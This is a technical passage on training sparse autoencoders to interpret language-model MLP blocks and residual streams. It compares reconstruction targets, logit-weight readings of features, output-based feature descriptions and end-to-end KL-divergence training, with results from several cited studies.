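| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.31 |

The error (1, 1, −1) lies in the null space of W_out. Neurons 1 and 2 write (1, 0) and (0, 1), and neuron 3 writes (1, 1), so an excess in the first two cancels a shortfall in the third. The error (1, 0, 0) reaches the stream but raises all three logits by 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only (0, 1, 0) affects the predictions. It changes the logits by (0, 1, −1), which makes the probabilities about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The second-order formula gives a divergence of 0.33, which is slightly too high.

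Training an SAE on h would thus penalize the first error, which is harmless, three times as much as the third. Using the update as the target fixes this, but still penalizes the second and third errors equally. Using the logits as the target is worse in one respect, because the harmless second error now has the largest penalty. Subtracting the average row of W_U from each of its rows would remove that flaw, reducing the second error's penalty to 0 while the third's remains 2.

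No fixed matrix can reproduce the KL divergence on every token, though, because a logit error's effect on the divergence also depends on how confident the model is. If the starting probabilities are 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, the same change of (0, 1, −1) gives a divergence of about 0.001, almost 300 times less than before. Training on the KL divergence itself avoids the problem but takes more computation. Using the update as the target is a compromise that discards the errors that can never matter but gives the remaining directions the same weights on every token.

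How much this changes in practice depends on where an SAE's errors fall. If they were spread evenly over all directions of h, the expected error on the update would be the error on h times a constant (the average squared length of W_out's columns), and both measures would rank SAEs in the same order. Training might also bring the two measures closer together by giving the neurons roughly equal importance, but columns of equal length only guarantee that equally large errors in *single* neurons have the same effect on the update. In the one-layer model, errors along at least 384 of the 512 dimensions of h would still have no effect on the update, and training an SAE on h does not push its errors into those dimensions.

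### Features that merge in the update

One objection to the update is that W_out can erase distinctions that a dictionary for h would preserve. In the small block above, features with directions (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) share no neurons, yet both write (1, 1) to the stream. Suppose the first is active in French text and the second in the Latin names of plants. An SAE on h can learn a feature for each, but an SAE on m receives the same vector in both cases. It can therefore learn only one feature for both kinds of text, and anyone who reads that feature's top examples will probably call it polysemantic.

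Later layers cannot separate French from botany using this update either, because it is (1, 1) in both cases, whichever neurons produced it. Other parts of the residual stream, such as an earlier attention block's output, may still distinguish the two, but this MLP block does not contribute that distinction. The merged feature therefore accurately describes what the block writes, even if its examples look untidy.

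This reply is sufficient for explaining the update's effects but not its causes, because two separate causes are easier to describe than one mixture. A dictionary for h can include both features, and multiplying their columns by W_out then shows that they write the same thing to the residual stream.

Exact collisions of this kind are probably rare, but partial ones should be common. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.044 in 512 dimensions and 0.088 in 128. If W_out acted like a random matrix, features that are nearly perpendicular in h would overlap about twice as much in m. This extra interference affects both later layers and an SAE on m, but the SAE has only one matrix and a simple nonlinearity to handle it.

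A feature that lies entirely in the null space, such as (1, 1, −1), does not appear in m, so an autoencoder trained on m does not need to represent it, as expected from the implementation-detail argument.

### Equal error weights, different dictionaries

Training an SAE on h with the error ‖W_out(h − ĥ)‖² would weight errors exactly as training one on m does. The two SAEs could still learn different dictionaries, because a sparse code depends on more than how errors are weighted.

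An encoder can keep the French feature and the plant feature apart when it takes h as input, but not when it takes m. Even with h as input, merging the two features would not increase the error.

The sparsity penalty also depends on the space in which the SAE reconstructs. Suppose the SAE has to write the update (1, 1) using a single feature with a unit-length decoder column. In h, the column that needs the smallest activation points along (1, 1, 2), and the activation is about 0.82. Writing (1, −1) takes a column along (1, −1, 0) and an activation of 1.41. An SAE on m needs an activation of 1.41 for either update, because the two have the same length. With equal error weights and an equal penalty coefficient, the SAE on h is therefore penalized less for (1, 1) than the SAE on m is, and this can change which features it learns. A TopK rule removes the penalty on large activations, but the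 encoders still differ.

W_out maps 512 dimensions to 128, so it cannot preserve all lengths and angles. If it only rotated the activations, it would preserve them and these differences would vanish.

### The update and the whole stream

Later layers read m only as part of the stream r, which is an argument for making r the target. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* gives this reason for choosing r, which allows one to analyse "the total sum of previous output", much like the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer.

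The post describes 12 SAEs with about 25,000 features each. The number of active features rises from 12 per token at the first site to 71 at the tenth, while the variance explained falls from 99% to 92%. Some of the rise in active features comes from using the same sparsity penalty weight at every site, because the residual stream's vectors grow with depth, which increases the squared error faster than the penalty. Replacing the residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction raises the model's loss from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer.

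Many of these features come from earlier blocks, which is a problem for someone studying one MLP block. The post lists searching for redundant features in neighbouring layers as an open task, and there is evidence that such features are common. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* traced a feature for closing parentheses back through the layers of a small model and found that many of the features along the way represented similar things and pointed in similar directions.

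A dictionary for r still gives some information about a single block. Before the nonlinearity, a feature's encoder computes a weighted sum of the stream, which splits into one term per block. If the encoder row is w, the MLP's term is w · m. A feature whose sum was 2.0 before the block and 2.1 after it is strongly active, but the block contributed only 0.1. However, the features were trained to reconstruct the whole stream, so small additions by one block may not get features of their own.

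Conversely, a feature may be easy to find in r but hard to find in any single update. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Llama Scope* that the cause is cross-layer superposition, in which several blocks each write a small part of the same feature. Suppose four MLP blocks each add 0.25 along one direction, and the penalty weight λ is 0.6. An SAE with a feature in exactly that direction minimizes its loss by setting the activation to the true strength minus λ/2, or to zero if that is negative. In each update the strength is 0.25, below the threshold of 0.3, so the feature stays off. After the fourth block, the strength in the stream is 1, so the activation is 0.7.

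### SAEs on the update and on the stream compared

The same FVU disturbs the stream much less when the autoencoder reconstructs the update m than when it reconstructs the stream r itself. Suppose the update accounts for 4% of the variance of the stream. An FVU of 0.2 on m then disturbs the stream by 0.8% of its variance, and an FVU of 0.2 on r disturbs it by 20%. In the early experiments of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, replacing the stream after layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) from 25 to 40, an increase in loss of 0.47.

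Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed figures for both sites in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Their gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is, and applies the sparsity penalty only to the first computation, which avoids the downward bias in the activations. They trained SAEs on h in a one-layer model, and on the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. No model had SAEs on both h and m, so the two can't be compared directly, but the results do allow a comparison of m with r. The table pairs gated SAEs for Gemma-7B with 131,072 features each and similar L0. The loss increases are relative to the model's normal loss of 2.543.

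| Layer | Target | L0 | Loss increase with the reconstruction | Loss increase with zeros instead | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | update m | 45.2 | 0.025 | 0.234 | 89.1% |
| 6 | stream r | 45.9 | 0.031 | 13.6 | 99.8% |
| 13 | update m | 36.0 | 0.011 | 0.045 | 76.4% |
| 13 | stream r | 31.8 | 0.106 | 27.8 | 99.6% |
| 20 | update m | 24.4 | 0.018 | 0.146 | 87.8% |
| 20 | stream r | 28.0 | 0.251 | 17.0 | 98.5% |
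| 27 | update m | 27.3 | 0.832 | 23.6 | 96.5% |
| 27 | stream r | 25.9 | 1.461 | 9.9 | 85.3% |

At layer 20, the SAE on the stream has the better percentage of loss recovered but raises the loss 14 times as much. Because zeroing the stream is a poor baseline, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest reporting the raw increase in loss when comparing sites.

However, a small raw increase shows only that the replacement is safe for the model, and is weak evidence of how well the dictionary explains its target. Deleting the MLP's update at layer 20 produces an increase of 0.146, which is smaller than the increase from the SAE on the stream. Layer 13 shows the same pattern. At these layers, an SAE on m that had learned nothing and always output zero would beat the SAE on r. The gap between the sites also varies with depth, and at layer 6 the two increases are nearly equal. Layer 27 is unusual because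 deleting its update does more harm than deleting the stream, and only about 5% of the features in the dictionary for m were active on the test data.

Human raters judged 342 features from the two larger models as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the MLP output, the attention output and the stream (p = 0.92). With so few features per site, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The choice of SAE may also matter more at one site than another. On a scale from 0 to 2, gated SAEs scored 0.40 points higher than ordinary ones on MLP outputs, but showed no clear advantage at the other two sites.

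*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It used JumpReLU SAEs, in which each feature has a learned threshold and outputs zero below it. The FVU was roughly the same at all sites, but the increase in loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. The researchers explain this the same way as in the 4% example. A single block adds only a small fraction of the stream, so even a large relative error in its output is a small error in what later layers read.

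Gemma 2 also normalises the MLP's output, W_out h, before adding it to the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues trained on the vector after this normalisation, which is the update the block adds. How much an error in h changes this update also depends on the token, since the normalisation divides by a different number each time.

Lieberum and colleagues also found that reconstruction error rises with each token and then levels off for SAEs on the residual stream, but peaks at around the tenth token and then declines slightly for SAEs on the MLP output. They speculate that MLP blocks do a lot of local work, such as recognising short sequences of tokens, which needs little earlier context. If so, a dictionary for m shows this local work more clearly than a dictionary for r, because r also contains information that attention has gathered from further back.

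He and colleagues reached a different conclusion for Llama 3.1 8B. They trained 256 TopK SAEs and transcoders, covering every layer, and report that the SAEs on the residual stream generally did better than the others on sparsity, explained variance and the increase in loss. Part of this advantage may come from their definition of explained variance, which divides the squared error by the average squared length of the vector instead of its variance. An SAE can therefore raise its score by reproducing the average vector. If that vector accounts for half of the average squared length, always outputting it scores 50%, so the definition favours whichever site has the larger constant part. But the definition cannot explain the smaller increase in loss, which contradicts the results from both Gemma models. The models, training data and SAE designs all differ, so the conflict remains unresolved.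 The Gemma result on loss has the simpler explanation, and the figures for individual layers of Gemma-7B support it.

### Subtracting what earlier layers predict

If the main problem with r is that it repeats the work of earlier layers, one can try to remove the repetition before training. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, do this with residualized SAEs. They select several layers and fit a linear map with a constant, A r_early + c, that predicts the stream at each selected layer from the stream at the one before. The SAE for the later layer then learns to rebuild only the part that the map gets wrong:

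r_late − (A r_early + c)

To recover the full stream, they apply the map to the reconstruction of the earlier layer and add the SAE's output.

This target is similar to m but not identical. If the two sites were just before and just after an MLP block, subtracting r_early would leave exactly m. Subtracting the best linear prediction removes more. For example, if the block always shrinks one direction of the stream by 10%, that shrinking is part of m, and an SAE on m needs features for it. The residualized target leaves it out because the map A already accounts for it, so a description of the block's contribution would have to include A as well as the features. In the experiments, the selected layers are four to eight layers apart, so the target combines the contributions of several attention and MLP blocks.

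Poduval and colleagues compared residualized SAEs with ordinary SAEs on r, using 65,536 features per layer. In Pythia-1.4B, with four selected layers and between 40 and 320 active features per layer, the residualized SAEs explained 78% to 86% of the stream's variance, while the ordinary SAEs explained 82% to 90%. But the residualized SAEs' decoder directions were less redundant. With 80 active features, the average cosine similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.189, compared with 0.222 for the ordinary SAEs.

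Despite their larger error, the residualized SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary SAEs when each SAE read the stream of the unmodified model. With 320 active features, their loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the model itself. This reversal is what the error weights would suggest, since squared error on the stream counts many differences that hardly affect the output. However, the comparison is not perfectly even, because a residualized reconstruction at a later layer also draws on the active features of all the selected layers before it, while an ordinary SAE has only its own.

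Replacing all the layers in a single run is harder, because each SAE then receives a stream that earlier replacements have changed. In Pythia, residualized SAEs did better than ordinary ones in this test with 160 or 320 active features, but worse with very few. In Gemma 2 9B, with 160 active features and depending on the spacing of the layers, residualized SAEs increased the loss by 0.743 to 1.093 and ordinary ones by 1.591 to 2.371. The improvement is large, but even an increase of 0.743 doubles the model's perplexity.

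In Gemma, a classifier limited to one feature was also more accurate with residualized SAEs (84.0%) than with ordinary ones (78.6%). Poduval and colleagues then tested whether removing features could stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute without harming its real task. On this test, ordinary SAEs usually did better in Pythia. With 160 active features and removals at every selected layer, ordinary SAEs scored −0.013 and residualized SAEs scored −0.124. A negative score means that the removal made things worse. Poduval and colleagues suggest that removing residualized features from several layers at once can also remove information that the task needs.

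## Features as input detectors or as directions in logit space

In a one-layer model, only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after the MLP block. Each feature in a dictionary for that block therefore has a nearly fixed effect on every token's logit, and one can calculate this effect from the weights without running the model. Bricken and colleagues call these values logit weights. It is not obvious whether a feature should be defined by its logit weights or by the texts that activate it.

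### From a decoder column to logit weights

Let d be the decoder column of a feature in a dictionary for h, so that the feature writes to the update along W_out d. (In a dictionary for m, the column is already in the residual stream, so W_out drops out.) The final layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of the stream's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. The subtraction is linear, so a fixed matrix P can do it. The division is not, because the standard deviation depends on everything else in the stream. Bricken and colleagues approximate it with a fixed diagonal matrix S, which gives the logit weights

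ℓ = W_U S P W_out d

At activation f, the feature changes the logit of token t by about f ℓ_t, where ℓ_t is the feature's weight for that token. The team shifts each feature's weights so that their median is zero, which does not affect the predictions. A weight of 2 at an activation of 3 adds about 6 to a token's logit, which multiplies its odds relative to a token with the median weight by e⁶, or about 400.

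Fixing S has little effect on the list of favoured tokens. If the stream has twice its usual standard deviation at some position, every feature's effects halve, but their order stays the same. Logit weights can also be a poor guide to a feature's effect if its activations are too small for the weights to matter, or if the feature is active only where something else has already made its favoured tokens very unlikely. Bricken and colleagues found no sign of either problem when they removed features from the model.

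### Two readings of the base64 feature

The base64 feature from the earlier example, A/1/2357, promotes fragments such as "zc" and "qn". We can read it as an input detector, where the block detects base64 and raises the logits of these fragments as a result. We can also read it as a direction in logit space that points towards these fragments. The block's update usually has almost no component in this direction, but it has a large one in a few contexts, which happen to be base64.

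The detector reading follows the order of events in the model, since the text causes the activation and the activation changes the logits. The logit reading is closer to how the SAE finds the feature. The SAE's input, h, is one linear map away from the logit update (apart from the normalisation), but an embedding, an attention block and a ReLU separate it from the text. A direction in h is therefore roughly a direction in logit space, although an SAE on h also reconstructs activity in the null space of W_out and weights errors differently than an SAE on the logit update would.

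A feature with sensible logit weights could be either an input detector or a direction in logit space. Training adjusts W_out so that a pattern of neuron activations common in base64 text raises the logits of tokens that tend to follow such text. A feature that detects any input category with its own typical continuations should therefore end up with matching logit weights.

Base64 is also a poor test case because more base64 usually follows it, so the feature gets nearly the same label under both readings. The readings differ more in how well they explain where the feature is active. A/1/2357 is active mainly on letters in base64 and not on single digits, where A/1/2364 is active instead. A base64 detector would be expected to include those digits, but the logit weights explain the split. Both features promote largely the same fragments, except that A/1/2364 has much lower weights on digits.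 The tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit never follows a single-digit token. The right prediction after a digit therefore differs from the one after a letter, and the dictionary has a separate direction for it.

A third feature, A/1/1544, responds to base64 that encodes ASCII text. ASCII characters never use the highest bit of a byte, so the first character in each group of four must be A–Z or a–f, which again changes what can come next. A simple formula for recognising base64 also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. This is one reason the formula's score has a correlation of only 0.38 with the activation of A/1/2357.

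### The feature for "the" in materials science

Claude describes A/1/1078 as active on the word "the", especially in materials science writing. It is hard to see why a network with 512 neurons would detect such a peculiar category of input. Bricken and colleagues had not expected such features either, but one of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred that mainly respond to "the" in different contexts.

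A/1/1078 is less strange in light of its logit weights, which promote words such as "magnetic", "coupling", "electron" and "scattering". On the logit reading, the feature is active where making these words more likely improves the prediction. Materials scientists often write "the" before them, and the training data include many scientific papers, so "the" in materials science text dominates the feature's examples. If the logit reading is right, the feature should also be active on other words that can come before the promoted ones, and it sometimes seems to be active on "each" and "with" in similar passages.

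A general feature for "the" and a general feature for materials science cannot always replace a feature for "the" in materials science, because the logit effects of separate features add up. Suppose the best adjustment to the logit for "magnetic" is +1 after "the" in general text, +1 after other words in materials science, and +5 after "the" in materials science. The two general features give only +2 in the last case, so a third, more specific feature must supply the other 3. Bricken and colleagues believe that the model uses such combined features to some extent. They also think the sparsity penalty may favour combined features, in which case these features would come partly from the SAE.

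### Observations that could separate the readings

An input that falls outside a feature's apparent category but calls for the same next tokens should activate the feature if it is a logit direction, but not if it is a detector. The DNA feature, A/1/2937, is active on the punctuation after the 5 in "5'-TCT", which comes just before a DNA sequence but isn't part of it. Removing the feature makes the model worse at predicting the letters that follow. Another feature, A/0/341, seems to respond to "the" in mathematical text and promotes nouns such as "denominator". It is also active on "this" and "special", which can come before the same kind of noun phrase. Both cases favour the logit reading. Redefining the DNA feature's category as "places where DNA is about to appear" would preserve the detector reading, but that category already describes the output.

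Features that respond to the same inputs but have different effects could be evidence for detectors. A/1/3949 and B/1/3321, from transformers A and B, seem to be a weak example. Both respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and their activations have a correlation of 0.98. Their logit weights are negatively correlated, but both features strongly promote the full stop that comes after "pone". The remaining weights look like interference and may hardly matter, because they concern tokens that were already implausible.

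To measure effects that matter, Bricken and colleagues multiply the feature's activation at each position j by its logit weight for the token that actually comes next:

f(j) × ℓ(token at j + 1)

Features from the two transformers that have similar activations also tend to be similar on this measure. So in these models the two readings mostly identify the same features, and the logit reading's advantage is that it explains their boundaries better.

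A cleaner test would be to retrain the model after replacing the words that follow "the" in materials science papers with words typical of general text. The retrained model could still have a feature that detects this context, but a logit direction specific to the context would no longer help predict the next word.

### Autoencoding the logits themselves

If features are directions in logit space, one could train an SAE on the logit update directly, but the SAE would be much larger. In GPT-2 small, an SAE with 25,000 features would need about 2.5 billion weights for the logit update, compared with 38 million for m.

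But logit updates fill only a tiny part of logit space, because each one is W_U S P m for some update m. In GPT-2 small, they all lie in a subspace of at most 768 dimensions. A singular value decomposition writes W_U S P as U Σ Vᵀ, where U has perpendicular columns of length one and Σ contains a scale factor for each direction. Multiplying by U does not change lengths, so the squared error on the logit update equals the squared error on Σ Vᵀ m, which has no more coordinates than m. Autoencoding the logit update therefore amounts to autoencoding m after rescaling it along the columns of V.

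*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) tested how much this stretching matters by training some SAEs on a model's logits, after subtracting the average logit, and others on the same information without the scale factors. If one direction has a factor of 100 and another a factor of 1, squared error on the logits weights them 10,000 to 1.

One experiment used data made by adding two of 16 known directions in an eight-dimensional space, with the largest scale factor 100 times the smallest. The scores below are average cosine similarities between the true and learned directions.

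| Space in which they generated the sparse data | SAE on logits | SAE without scale factors |
|---|---|---|
| Before scaling | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| After scaling, in logit space | 0.84 | 0.48 |

Logits are therefore the better target if the true features are sparse directions in logit space, but in a real model the true features are unknown. In three language models, the SAEs without scale factors reconstructed the unscaled vectors better in all 18 settings, and the SAEs on logits reconstructed the logits better in 17. Training time also matters, since longer training reduced the reconstruction gap from 0.0198 to 0.0016 in a test with small sets of output labels.

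Xiao and Wilson used the full logits, which are less suitable for studying one block because they also include contributions from the embedding, the attention blocks and any other MLPs. If the embedding alone is enough to predict "Francisco" after "San", an SAE on the full logits may learn a feature for this prediction even though the MLP contributes nothing to it. If attention raises a token's logit by 3 and the MLP lowers it by 3, the two contributions cancel and the full logits don't show the MLP's correction. Autoencoding the MLP's logit update avoids both problems, although the squared error still differs from the effect on the predictions.

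### Early blocks in deep models

Logit weights measure only a feature's direct effect on the logits, and in a deep model an early feature's effect through later blocks can be much larger. Suppose a feature directly raises a token's logit by 0.1. A later neuron reads the feature and adds another 2, but only if an attention head has found an opening quotation mark. The total effect is 2.1 when the head has found one and 0.1 otherwise, but the logit weight is 0.1 in both cases. The feature may also change where later positions attend, which a list of promoted tokens can't show.

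*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 that is active on the word "primary" and has its highest logit weights on variants of "primary". But amplifying it strongly makes the model write "school" repeatedly, as if "primary" had been the previous word. Later layers apparently use the feature as information about the current word and predict what comes after it. A layer 22 feature with high logit weights for "hair" is much better described as a direction in logit space, because amplifying it makes the model write about hair.

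They measured this difference with two scores based on the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights for each feature. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score is roughly how much the probability of the best-ranked of the 20 rises when the feature is amplified after a neutral prompt. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" feature scores 0 and 0.81. In samples of 100 features per layer, input scores were high in the first half of the model and output scores were high in the last third. Few features scored high on both.

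Choosing features by output score also helps with steering, which means amplifying a feature to change what the model writes. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over earlier results on a steering benchmark, but their own rerun without filtering by output score also beat those results. The strictest filter raised the rerun's score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31.

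Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use weights alone to separate a feature's input side from its output side. They compare its encoder weights with the token embeddings and its decoder direction with W_U. A feature counts as aligned with tokens if its ten best matches are similar in spelling and in embedding, and if a few tokens dominate its scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features with output alignment rises from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. Input alignment is very common in the earliest layers and negligible after the first third of the model.

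In Gemma 2, output alignment is common in both early and late layers. But Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so an early feature that recognises a token can also seem to promote it, as the "primary" feature does. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices, so its results are a better guide. The percentages depend on the thresholds, and the spelling criterion would probably exclude A/1/2357, because "zc" and "qn" have no letters in common. The method may therefore miss many features with meaningful logit weights.

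Liu and Deng also removed output-aligned features on the texts that activated them most. The logit of a feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of matched size. This confirms that the weights can predict real effects, though only where the features are most active.

A feature that is one direction in logit space should change the logits in the same proportions wherever it is active. In the one-layer model this holds by construction, apart from the normalisation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang (2026) tested this by removing the same feature in many contexts and comparing the resulting changes in the logits. Consistent one-dimensional effects were rare for every type of SAE in the study. The effects of features for fixed information, such as factual attributes,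 more often stayed within a few dimensions, while those of features for context-dependent operations were mostly diffuse. Some features may therefore be better described by a small subspace of logit changes than by a single direction.

### Describing features by their outputs

Most automated descriptions of features come from the texts that activate them most strongly. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, contrast these with output-based descriptions, the simplest of which lists the tokens with the highest logit weights. Frequent words can appear on many such lists because their output vectors tend to be long. One alternative corrects for this by scoring a token t as

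p(t | feature) × log p(feature | t)

which lowers the score of tokens that match many features.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared three sources of feature descriptions: activating texts, logit weights, and the tokens whose logits changed most when they amplified the feature on random prompts. The last method also captures the feature's indirect effects through later layers. To test a description against inputs, they checked whether sentences written to fit it activated the feature more than neutral sentences did. To test it against outputs, they gave a language model three sets of text and asked it to use the description to pick the set generated with that feature amplified.

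Descriptions based on activating texts usually scored higher on the input test, and output-based descriptions scored higher on the output test, often by up to 15% to 30%. Combining them generally gave the best results on both. But for SAE features of MLP blocks, even the best methods passed the output test only about 45% to 50% of the time, compared with about 66% for features of the residual stream and 33% for random guessing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP block changes the stream only gradually, which makes its features harder to steer.

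Output-based descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a feature. The team took features in Gemma 2 2B that appeared dead and tried prompts based on the tokens those features promote or suppress. This activated 62% of such features in the residual stream but only 9.1% in MLP blocks. The test was lenient, since a feature needed to activate on only one of 1,600 prompts. Most of the successful prompts contained just one token after the start-of-text marker, so some of these features may just detect the token they appear to promote.

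Finally, the team compared input and output descriptions by hand for 100 features that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. One feature with complementary descriptions is active in texts about business competition and promotes words related to war. Together, its descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest on its own.

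## Measuring the error at the model's predictions: end-to-end training

Logit weights miss a feature's effects through later blocks, and squared error on the logits penalizes changes that don't affect the probabilities. End-to-end training avoids both problems by measuring the error at the model's predictions. The SAE still reads an internal vector v and outputs an estimate v̂. Training replaces v with v̂ in the model, runs the remaining layers with their weights fixed, and computes the KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones. The gradient of this divergence passes back through the later layers to the SAE, so training penalizes an error in v̂ only if it changes the predictions.

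Attention carries information forward, so a change to v at one token can also affect the predictions at later tokens. The baselines in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) include one SAE that minimizes the divergence on the tokens where its reconstruction is inserted and another that minimizes it on the tokens that follow.

### Three losses for the same autoencoder

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs of the same design with three different losses. Let r⁽ˡ⁾ be the residual stream at layer l of a model with L layers, f the feature activations and y the model's predictions. A hat marks the value of a quantity once the reconstruction is in place. The local loss is the ordinary one:

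‖r⁽ˡ⁾ − r̂⁽ˡ⁾‖² + φ ‖f‖₁

The end-to-end loss replaces the reconstruction error with the divergence:

KL(ŷ, y) + φ ‖f‖₁

The end-to-end loss with downstream reconstruction also compares the stream at every later layer with its original value:

KL(ŷ, y) + φ ‖f‖₁ + β/(L − l) Σₖ ‖r̂⁽ᵏ⁾ − r⁽ᵏ⁾‖², for k from l + 1 to L − 1

The constant φ weights the sparsity penalty, and β weights the later-layer errors. The last loss leaves out the error at layer l so that the SAE can drop information that later layers ignore. This freedom is limited because blocks only add to the residual stream, so whatever is missing at layer l is usually still missing at layer l + 1, where the loss does count it.

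### Results on the residual stream of GPT-2 small

The main experiments trained SAEs on the residual stream before layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero. Each SAE had 46,080 features and trained on about 400 million tokens of web text. The table compares SAEs that raise the model's loss by similar amounts. A feature counts as in use if it was active at least once in 500,000 tokens.

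| Layer | Training loss | L0 | Features in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | end-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | with downstream reconstruction | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | end-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
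| 10 | end-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | with downstream reconstruction | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

The local SAEs needed roughly twice as many active features per token (L0), or more, for about the same increase in loss. The losses match least closely at layer 10, where the mismatch favours the end-to-end methods. At layer 6, both end-to-end methods raised the loss by less than 45% as much as local training did at the same L0. The advantage was smaller at layer 10, where end-to-end SAEs with an L0 similar to the local one's raised the loss by about 65% and 71% as much. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training, but the extra computation does not explain the gap at layer 6, because a larger dictionary or twice as much data made no noticeable difference to the local SAEs there.

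The evidence for smaller dictionaries is weaker. When Braun and colleagues matched SAEs at layer 6 by L0 instead of by loss, the end-to-end SAE used 25,000 features and the local one used 21,000. They also found that a higher learning rate reduces the number of features used by every type of SAE, so the count depends partly on training settings.

One example from layer 10 shows how squared error can waste features. The stream varies most along a direction that is almost exactly that of the huge activations at the first token of a text. The local SAE had a cluster of hundreds of features pointing partly away from this direction. The SAE with downstream reconstruction had almost none, and it reproduced the stream's component along this direction poorly everywhere except at the first token. But this component hardly matters at the other tokens. When Braun and colleagues replaced it with the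 value from an unrelated text, they measured a divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 highest-variance directions.

The team also had GPT-4 Turbo describe about 200 features per SAE and GPT-3.5 Turbo predict their activations from the descriptions. At similar L0, scores for the downstream variant and the local SAE did not differ significantly. At similar loss, the downstream variant scored higher at layers 2 and 6, by 0.08 and 0.10, and about the same at layer 10. The local SAEs in the second comparison had about twice as many active features, so sparsity alone might explain the downstream variant's advantage.

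None of these results concerns an MLP block. Braun and colleagues also used the residual stream in a smaller set of runs on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on short stories, and they leave other locations in the model to future work.

### The same predictions by a different route

An SAE that preserves the model's predictions may not preserve the computation behind them. Suppose the residual stream at some layer contains a direction meaning "the current word is 'primary'", and a later neuron reads it and raises the logit of "school" by 2. An SAE could leave out this direction and instead write a different one that raises the logit by 2 through the unembedding alone. The KL divergence would be zero if nothing else changed. Anyone reading the dictionary would conclude that the model already predicts "school" at this layer, when it has only identified the current word.

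Braun and colleagues raised this concern, and their measurements support it. At every later layer, the residual stream was much further from its original value with the end-to-end SAE than with a local SAE that worsened the predictions by a similar amount. Dictionaries trained from two random seeds also had quite different features under the end-to-end loss, but similar features under the other two losses. Many different dictionaries can apparently produce the same predictions, so the KL divergence is no lower for the one that matches the model's own computation.

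Part of the error comes from scale. At layer 10, excluding the first token, the end-to-end SAE's output averaged 15% of the original vector's length, compared with 91% for the local SAE. The sparsity penalty favours small activations, and later blocks normalise the stream before using it, which removes the shrinkage from their input. But these blocks' own outputs stay roughly their usual size, so they make up too much of the stream. Rescaling the vectors before comparing them greatly reduced the gap but didn't change the overall pattern.

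Adding the downstream term addresses the objection fairly well. It brought the errors in later layers close to those of the local SAE, made the features stable across seeds and kept most of the gain in sparsity. At layer 6, the SAE trained with this term used 36.8 active features, compared with 27.5 for the plain end-to-end SAE, but it increased the model's loss less.

However, the term uses squared error, which can give little weight to a small change of route. If the stream has a squared length of 10,000, swapping one direction of length 1 for another at right angles to it adds only 2 to the squared error, or 0.02% of the stream's squared length. That swap could still be all that separates identifying "primary" from predicting "school". Increasing β would penalize the swap more, but would also push the autoencoder back toward reproducing parts of the stream that don't affect the predictions.

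A more direct test would delete the later neuron in both the original model and the model with the reconstruction. The logit of "school" should drop by about 2 in both models if the SAE has preserved the route, but only in the original if the SAE has bypassed the neuron.

### Adding the KL divergence at the end of training

The extra computation needed for end-to-end training grows with the number of dictionaries. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) estimates that training six SAEs end-to-end at a middle layer can take up to 48 times as much language-model computation as training them on a shared set of stored activations. Each end-to-end step needs two forward passes and a backward pass, which together take four times as much computation as one forward pass. Running the model to its last layer instead of stopping halfway doubles this, and the SAEs cannot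 share stored activations, which multiplies it by six.

His alternative is to train an ordinary SAE and add the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. The loss, apart from any sparsity penalty, becomes

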